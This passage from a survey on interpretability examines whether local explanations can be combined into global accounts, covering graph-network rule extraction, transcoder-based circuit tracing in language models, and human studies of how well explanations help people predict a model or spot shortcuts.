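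The nitro result is weaker evidence. Azzolin and colleagues chose the threshold for counting an edge as highlighted by finding where PGExplainer best matched the known pattern, so the search relied partly on already knowing the answer. The formula's predictions also differ from the network's on 19% of the test molecules. The formula cannot express that compounds with three or more fused rings also tend to be mutagenic, because its only two concepts are "nitro group" and "everything else".

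A person also has to inspect and name the clusters before the raw formula for two shapes is readable. The formula has nine alternatives built from six numbered concepts. One cluster contains a mixture of subgraphs with two or more shapes.

Errors in the local explanations carry over as well. Suppose PGExplainer misses the wheel in a graph with a house and a wheel. The vector then contains only the house, and even a perfect formula gives the wrong class. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest using the formula's fidelity to judge the local explainer, but low fidelity could also come from poor clusters or too few concepts.

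### Formulas whose parts do not exist

GraphTrail (Armgaan and colleagues, 2024) also builds logical formulas from subgraph concepts, but chooses the concepts with Shapley values. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that such methods measure fidelity with the internal concept vectors, whereas users see the subgraphs drawn to illustrate them. GraphTrail's formula for the mutagenicity data had a fidelity of 66%, but according to Geng and colleagues, none of its subgraphs was chemically valid or occurred in the dataset. Their own method competes with GraphTrail, but the objection is sound in principle, because a user can't apply a formula to a new molecule if its subgraphs don't exist.

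LogicXGNN takes its conditions from the network's hidden layers instead of from local explanations. It describes each node by the shape of its surroundings and which informative hidden units are on. In the toy network that detects nitro groups, the nitrogen and the ring carbon next to it both have three neighbours, but the hidden unit is on only for the nitrogen. A decision tree built on these descriptions gives the rule for the class. Another tree translates the hidden unit's state into atoms, here a nitrogen with two oxygens.

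Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN scored more than 20% higher on average than earlier methods when they measured fidelity with the final subgraphs, and that it ran 10 to 100 times faster.

*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeX, which also works from hidden layers but is meant to reproduce the score of every class. Each rule has a weight and a vector, and TreeX feeds the weighted sum of the active rules' vectors into the network's own final layers. Users can switch off one rule and see how much each class score changes. This measures the rule's effect in the reconstruction, which may differ from its effect in the original network.

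Lu and colleagues report that TreeX matches the network's predictions about as well as or better than earlier rule methods, and runs up to 20 times faster. These results and those for LogicXGNN come from the papers that introduce the methods. If they hold up, anyone with access to the network's internals may be able to extract rules without first producing local explanations.

### A typical graph or a small change

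Other methods explain a class with example graphs instead of formulas. XGNN builds a graph step by step, using reinforcement learning to raise the network's score for the class. GNNInterpreter learns to generate graphs that the network is likely to assign to the class, as Kakkad and colleagues describe. Neither method needs a sample of inputs to explain, so both could reveal behaviour that never occurs in the data.

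But one typical graph can't express alternatives or exceptions. For the class with two shapes, the result might be a graph with a house and a grid. It wouldn't show that a house and a wheel also fit the class, or what happens when a third shape is present. A high-scoring graph may also not resemble any graph in the real data.

In tests by Azzolin and colleagues, XGNN found no graph that the network assigned to the opposite class with at least 50% confidence. The comparison put XGNN at a disadvantage, because it relies on knowledge of the subject to build valid graphs and the team deliberately gave it almost none for this dataset.

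GCFExplainer looks for counterfactuals, which are graphs similar to a given one that the network classifies differently. It edits training graphs at random, tending to return to graphs it has already visited, and then selects a small set that includes counterfactuals for many inputs. For nitro compounds, one counterfactual might be a ring whose nitrogen has lost an oxygen. This could help a chemist change a molecule so that the network classifies it as harmless. But it shows only that a certain change is enough to flip the prediction, and the user has to guess the general condition.

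*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that counterfactuals found after training can be unstable, and makes the search for shared ones part of training. The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain one already in use.

### When the rules outgrow the reader

Some simple functions need a huge number of rules. "Exactly two of three shapes" needs three rules, one for each pair, and "exactly two of ten" needs 45. For the product of 20 features that are each −1 or 1, changing any one feature flips the product's sign, so every exact rule has to mention all 20, and it takes 524,288 rules to list the cases where the product is 1. A method that returns five rules for such a model must get many cases wrong or leave them out.

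The published tests provide little evidence of how many rules a large network would need. The CFIRE study uses tables with 4 to 57 columns. The GLocalX study uses tables with up to 88 columns and leaves images and text to future work. Three of TreeX's five datasets are synthetic, and much of the evidence for the other graph methods comes from graphs with planted shapes and from small molecules.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that real data rarely come with a known correct explanation to compare a rule with. It suggests that scientists treat explanations as hypotheses and test them. But for a rule about nitro groups, a laboratory experiment would test the chemistry, not the network. Nitro groups may well cause mutations even if the network relies on something that usually occurs alongside them.

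## Do traces of a language model's computation hold beyond one prompt?

Circuit tracing is meant to show how a language model's layers arrive at an output, which rules can fail to do even when they match a network's answers. It follows the computation behind one output through the model's internal features. Like a heatmap, a trace explains a single prediction. But the features and the weights between them stay the same across prompts, so traces may be easier than heatmaps to combine into a global account.

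### Imitating a layer with readable features

Feed-forward layers are the main obstacle to tracing a computation beyond one prompt, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders can turn the activations before and after such a layer into readable features, but they don't show how the layer computes the second set from the first. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature on one prompt. An experiment on that prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

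They therefore developed an earlier proposal, the transcoder. This auxiliary network has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a layer's input-output mapping instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on the layer's input x. The transcoder then adds the feature's decoder vector to the output in proportion to that activation. Training minimises

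$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

where MLP(x) is the output of the original feed-forward layer, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z lists the features' activations. The first term penalises differences between the two outputs, and the second penalises activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than sparse-autoencoder features. In a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse-autoencoder features.

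### A replacement model for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

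When they replaced every feed-forward layer of the research model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. The errors of the individual layers build up. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation layers. Freeze both at these values.
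2. Replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's output as a constant error term.

On this prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model. With attention and normalisation frozen, a feature's direct contribution to another feature's input is its activation multiplied by a constant, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function.

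An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of all the direct paths from s to t on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so the graph accounts for that input completely, although some of the account may consist of unexplained error terms. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%.

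For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths working in parallel. In one, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which supports sums that end in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, partly through a feature that responds to sums near 92. Together the paths produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing those for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the paths behave less neatly than the diagram suggests.

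Such a graph describes the computation on one prompt only, because its active features, frozen values and error terms all come from that prompt. Suppose a feature with activation 2 influences a feature at a later token through one attention head, with a strength of 0.7 before multiplying by the attention weight. If the attention weight is 0.5, the edge is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7. On another prompt, with the same activation and strength, the attention weight might be 0.1, and the edge would shrink to 0.14. This change can't be predicted from the first graph, because attention weights are held fixed when the graph is built. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

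The error terms can also hide the computation. In one test, the model refused a disguised request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### A connection that stays the same

Part of each edge does hold beyond the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one at the same token is a product of two factors:

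$$\underbrace{a_s}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\times\;\underbrace{(d_s\cdot e_t)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here d is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and e is the encoder vector of the later one. Their dot product is the virtual weight, the strength of the direct connection between the two features. If the decoder vector is (1, 0.5) and the encoder vector is (0.8, −0.2), the virtual weight is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.7. The earlier feature then contributes 1.4 to the later feature's input when its activation is 2, and nothing when its activation is 0. The weight is the same on every prompt.

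Virtual weights separate the strength of a connection from the activity of the earlier feature, which an average would combine. An edge of 1.4 could be a weak connection from a very active feature or a strong connection from a barely active one. With the virtual weights, a researcher can list every earlier feature that could directly activate the later one, including features that are inactive on the current prompt.

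The same calculation works for the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the model, shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could guess from these tokens, without looking at any text that activated the feature, that it responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

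### Readable for arithmetic, hard to read elsewhere

Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to look for circuits that hold across prompts. They had some success with addition. They ran 10,000 prompts covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten prompts. Most connections between these features made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The path found for 36 + 59 is therefore one case of a more general circuit.

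The weights also helped explain refusals. Features for "harmful requests" received input from features for specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand.

A major reason is interference. For each token, all features write to and read from one shared vector, which has far fewer entries than there are features. In a vector with two entries, three features might read from the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature that writes (1, 0) then has a virtual weight of 1 to the first and −0.5 to each of the others, even if those two are unrelated to it. With millions of features, such accidental connections are very common. When the researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many led to seemingly unrelated concepts.

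They tried to filter out the accidents by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{weighted}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Suppose the virtual weight V is 0.7 and the source feature has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens. If the target has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and the weighted connection is 1.4. If the target is active only on the last two tokens, the weighted connection is 0. For the game feature, this weighting removed many unrelated connections.

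However, weighting makes the connection depend on the data. The weighted connection resembles an average over many attribution graphs, so rare behaviour can disappear from it, as it can from averaged SHAP values. It can also miss inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If the suppression always works, the two kinds of feature are never active together, and their connection gets a weight of 0 although it determines the output.

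Virtual weights between features at the same token also leave out everything that passes through attention. Features are often narrower than the concepts a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature for saying "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders capture more of the computation, but they seemed to make the features less general. The researchers therefore group related features by hand for each prompt. Different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism generalises.

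Even on its own prompt, a graph only approximates how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

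They also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on later features. This is encouraging, but with attention frozen, the method almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match the graph, so such experiments are informative mainly as a test of the effects further along the chain.

### Why the model looks where it looks

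Freezing attention can remove the most interesting part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this step. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of the vector at the token that looks, a fixed matrix W, and the vector at the token it looks at. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

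$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^\top W v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The a's and b's are the activations at the two tokens, and u and v are the features' vectors. Each pair again combines activations that depend on the prompt with a connection strength that is the same for every prompt, at least in standard attention layers. In the Sally example, part of the score comes from features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on "Sally" for the relevant heads, the model suggested generic aunt names instead.

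Their most interesting evidence for a reusable mechanism comes from questions about whether a statement is correct. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" more strongly when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first computes the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

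This suggests that a circuit found on one prompt can explain what the model does on a very different one. But the evidence comes from a few examples, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect heads to play only one role across all texts. To keep track of individual heads, they used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, which made the paths through the feed-forward layers nonlinear. They warn that the resulting attributions may be highly specific to the prompt. The method also explains scores one position at a time, although the softmax makes the attention each position gets depend on the scores of the others.

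### Counting accidental connections in a tiny model

It is hard to prove that a suspicious virtual weight in a large model is an accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure what each weight does. They rewrote the model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and possible next tokens, which expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

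The direct path from the current token to the next shows why interference is unavoidable. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, this path has almost 17 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096). The model computes all of them from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training cannot set each weight separately.

When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path supports "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, though only slightly, because the contributions of other paths outweigh it.

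Turner and his co-authors use two measures to identify such weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. If a weight adds an amount a to the score of one token with probability p, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\,a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

averaged over the training text. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives only 0.0002, while adding 1 to that of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105. The smaller weight has about 500 times the effect. Helpfulness measures how much the model's loss, its average prediction error, rises when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm.

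A weight's size was a poor guide to either measure. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights supported parts of Chinese characters, as expected. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights connected it to Arabic script. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and put "E" in second place. Nearly all of the most effective weights in the whole model were helpful.

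Some weights are misleading because another path cancels their effect. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. These inputs matter less than they seem to, because position information arriving through attention almost exactly offsets their variation.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights first. The table shows the rise in loss, which was about 3.33 nats at the end of training (a nat is a unit of information):

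| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 70% of the model's virtual weights has almost no effect on its predictions, but the remaining 99 million are still far too many to read. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, severely damaged its predictions. In a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, although many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but this doesn't account for interactions when removing many weights together. They suspect that further progress requires better units than single tokens and the current features, rather than a better way of ranking the weights.

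A one-layer model is useful here because both ends of the path from "IN" to "utions" are ordinary tokens, so the odd connection can't be the result of a badly chosen feature. But the model cannot show how features build on one another across many feed-forward layers, and it was still improving when training stopped. Larger models also compress their features through a shared vector, so they probably have interference as well. The 70% figure may not apply to them, and the two measures require too much computation to calculate for every weight in a large model.

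### Averaging the scores of sparse features

Another way to summarise internal features is to average their SHAP values over many texts, as people do for the columns of a table. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small with short film reviews. They trained simple classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the model's sparse-autoencoder features and computed SHAP values for these classifiers. They then set one feature at a time to 0 in GPT-2 itself and measured whether this shifted the model towards "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word.

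At first, the SHAP values for the individual sentence seemed much better than the averages at identifying the features with the strongest effects. But many features that matter on average are inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to 0 changes nothing. The table gives the rank correlations with the measured effects when the comparison includes only active features:

| Classifier and question | SHAP for the sentence | Averaged SHAP |
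|---|---|---|
| Linear: how strong is the effect? | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear: in which direction? | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Small network: how strong is the effect? | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Small network: in which direction? | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The sentence's own SHAP values are better than averaged values only at predicting the direction of a feature's effect. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. If the weight is 2 and the activation is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the SHAP values are −1 and 1, which average to 0 even though the weight is positive. This cancellation may explain part of the advantage. In a separate test that increased the activations, the classifier's fixed weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.05 for averaged SHAP values.

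None of these correlations is high. The SHAP values also explain the added classifiers rather than GPT-2 directly. Different attribution methods agreed with one another far better than with the measured effects, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

### Letting language models read the graphs

Combining traces from many prompts also requires someone to read them. Grouping and naming the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended attribution graphs to a model that takes images as well as text, but still relied on human experts to group and name the features.

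Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to describe each feature from texts that activate it and then sort the descriptions into groups. They tested this on 100 questions that require an intermediate step. For example, when asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model being studied has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The procedure found a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. Suppressing this group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the correct answer more likely.

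Annotating a graph cost between about 5 and 60 cents, depending on its size, so Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A second language model picked ten for human review, and two of these were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model under study continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model later completed the name of a river. For arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to capture the known circuit. The procedure also names the groups separately for each graph, so the annotated graphs are still separate local explanations.

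*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups neurons across a set of prompts instead. It measures which input tokens drive each neuron and which next tokens the neuron supports, then averages the similarity of two neurons over the prompts where both appear. A language model proposes a label for each group. Another model reads only the label and predicts the group's inputs or outputs, and the label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

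On questions about state capitals, the automatic labels scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while labels written by people scored 0.78 and 0.65. The automatic labels had an advantage because the procedure generates several candidates and keeps the one with the best score.

A label can correctly describe when a group of features is active and still be wrong about what the group does. So Birardi and Paulo (2026) test their groups by moving features between prompts in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They first run the features of one graph on a few related prompts. On the Dallas question alone, one feature seems to respond to the word "is". Across the related prompts, it is active on different small words just before "capital", so its role is to promote "capital".

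For the test, they suppress the groups for one city, state and capital and amplify those from another state's graph. If the labels are right, the model should name the other capital. Birardi and Paulo did the same for three other kinds of facts and compared the results with random features from the same layers:

| Fact | Swaps that worked, labelled groups | Swaps that worked, random features |
|---|---|---|
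| Capital of a US state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates are somewhat optimistic, because each swap counts the best of seven combinations of groups, at a strength chosen by search. The random features had the same advantage but still mostly failed, so features from one prompt can play the expected role on another, at least for questions with the same structure. The swaps do not test whether the connections between those features also carry over.

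## How can a global account built from local explanations be tested?

Swapping features between prompts is a demanding test because the labels have to predict what the model will output next. Other global accounts can be tested in a similar way, by using them to predict the model's outputs on inputs that weren't used to build the accounts. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

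### Predicting the model on new inputs

Suppose a set of rules covers 70% of new inputs and matches the model on 95% of those. For the remaining 30%, the account falls back on a default, the model's most common answer, which is right 60% of the time. The score of the whole account is

$$0.70\times0.95 + 0.30\times0.60 = 0.665 + 0.18 = 84.5\%$$

If the default is also right on 60% of the covered inputs, using it everywhere would score 60%, so the rules add 24.5 percentage points.

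Fidelity alone doesn't show how little some rules explain. Rules that are always right but cover only 2% of inputs would raise the score from 60% to 60.8%. Rules can also cover inputs that were easy to predict without them. If the model gives its most common answer on 95% of the covered inputs, the default of always predicting that answer scores 84.5% by itself, and the rules add nothing.

Even predicting every output correctly doesn't establish the mechanism. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and another computes 2·ReLU(x) − x. Both output the absolute value of x, so the same account predicts both perfectly. But with the ReLU(x) unit switched off in each, the first network outputs 0 at x = 3 and the second outputs −3. To support a claim about the mechanism, an account has to predict the effects of such changes.

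A global account can also score well while naming the wrong feature. If every zebra photograph in a collection has a watermark, "stripes means zebra" and "watermark means zebra" predict equally well on held-out photographs from the same collection. Telling the two accounts apart requires photographs that have only one of the two features.

### Merged explanations and simpler alternatives

Many papers on merged explanations, including those on formulas for graph networks, report fidelity. Few recent studies seem to also compare the merged account with both the original explanations and a simple model of the whole dataset. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) makes both comparisons. Its method starts with hundreds of local explanations, each a small model that can make predictions, and picks a few that together fit the data best.

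Seppäläinen and colleagues tested their method, which selects a few small models from a larger set of local explanations, on 12 tabular datasets, four of them with neural networks. For a new input, they find the most similar training input and use the selected model that fitted it best. On the datasets they highlight, five small models predicted the original model's outputs on unseen inputs about as well as all 500 local explanations, and sometimes better. In artificial data with four groups, each following its own linear formula, the method approximately recovered all four.

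However, matching the full set of local explanations is not enough if the full set predicts poorly. On an income dataset, a single linear model fitted to all the data predicted the neural network's outputs on unseen inputs better than the full set did. Yet the linear model came within the allowed error for only about 60% of the training inputs, fewer than the local explanations did.

That last comparison favours the local explanations, because it counts an input as covered if *any* of the small models comes close to the right output. By this measure, a model that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no" would together cover every input of a yes-or-no classifier. The results on unseen inputs are better evidence because the procedure has to choose a model without access to the right output.

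### Can people predict the model?

Rules can make predictions by themselves, but a person has to interpret heatmaps and word scores. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people do this. The study recruited 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 answers in 39 tests.

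One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each network's correct and incorrect predictions appeared equally often, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. There were two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions.
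- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the network's prediction, and had to predict the output for an edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

Besides LIME and Anchors, the study included a prototype method, which shows a similar training example, and a decision-boundary method, which shows edits that flip the prediction. A fifth condition combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy for both tests together, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. Without explanations, students averaged 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes.

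| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on income data had a statistically significant effect. But ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time, so the LIME result needs replication. The prototype method also improved accuracy in the counterfactual test, by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. Its explanations come from a separate network built to classify by prototypes, so they don't directly explain the original network.

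The forward test is closer to a test of a global account, because students had to generalise from the explained examples to new ones. No method had a clear effect, with changes between −2.6 and +5.7 points. The margins of error were wide, so real benefits are still possible, and some students found it hard to remember what they had learned. Hase and Bansal didn't choose the examples to cover the data efficiently, as SP-LIME is designed to do, so better selection might have helped.

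In one failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the reason. Replacing that word and two others changed the network's prediction to negative. The edited sentence no longer contained the anchor, so the explanation gave the students no information about it. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

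Students' ratings of the explanations were not a useful substitute for the test. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were right more often after seeing explanations they rated highly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study with images and 1,150 online participants. It used the same three tasks as the CRAFT study, with about 240 people per task after screening, or roughly 30 per condition. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heatmaps. Some participants saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network at all. These are the accuracies in the last round, in percent:

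| Heatmaps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

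To tell huskies from wolves, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. People who saw Grad-CAM could learn this rule from a few images. The experimental condition accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on this task and 4% on the leaf task. On the fox task, where the network made many mistakes, no method had a significant effect. Gradient saliency was among the weakest methods for huskies and wolves but had the highest overall score for leaves.

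Methods that did better in deletion tests were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike, because knowing that the ears matter doesn't tell people which shape of ear matters. Their measurements fit this explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

Large studies with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict a classifier's outputs from concept-based explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends ConSim, warns that a language model can predict correctly without using the explanations if it can already classify the text itself.

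Explanations can also reveal the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second network to predict the first network's outputs, but also gives it an explanation for each new input. This tests the new local explanation rather than an account built beforehand. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) test explanations of single answers, not merged explanations.

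Findings also differ on whether adding global explanations to local ones helps people make their own decisions. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), global explanations helped in tasks such as predicting reoffending, where users wanted to know how each variable affects the outcome. They added work without helping when users could check a prediction by reading the text themselves.

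### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

A good overall score can hide a rare shortcut, so it makes sense to test separately whether explanations reveal one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. During training, images of one class had a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

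To check that the networks had learned these shortcuts, they first added the signal to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class linked with the signal. They classified a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

The next table compares heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The measure is SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps. A useful method should score high for a network that relies on the tag and low for one that ignores it.

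| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map even resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut.

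To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps on images without it. On hand images, three of the methods produced rather different heatmaps for the two networks, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a user has no normal network to compare with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. TCAV, which tests concepts the user chooses, detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested. The scores for the other concepts did not reveal the shortcut, and TCAV missed the blurred background even when they tested for it.

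They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning about shortcuts, people who saw no explanations gave the faulty classifier a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad, TCAV or the most influential training images gave it a median of 3, which is not a rejection. Among people who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

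A known shortcut is easier to find because the user can choose images that contain it, look at the class it supports and ask a yes-or-no question. The segment tables for horses and zebras had this advantage because "watermark" was already on the list. A user who suspects a tag may not need an explanation at all, since adding the tag to 100 images and counting how many predictions change is a more direct test. To find an unknown shortcut, the user has to search through every feature that might matter, including some that may be absent from the images at hand.

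*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may. So the negative results don't rule out every method.

### Choosing the scenes or explaining them

A collection of local explanations might help because of what each explanation shows or because someone chose informative examples. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) separated these effects for networks that play Pacman. The researchers trained three players with different rewards: one for the usual score, one only for eating power pills, and one with a penalty for being caught by ghosts.

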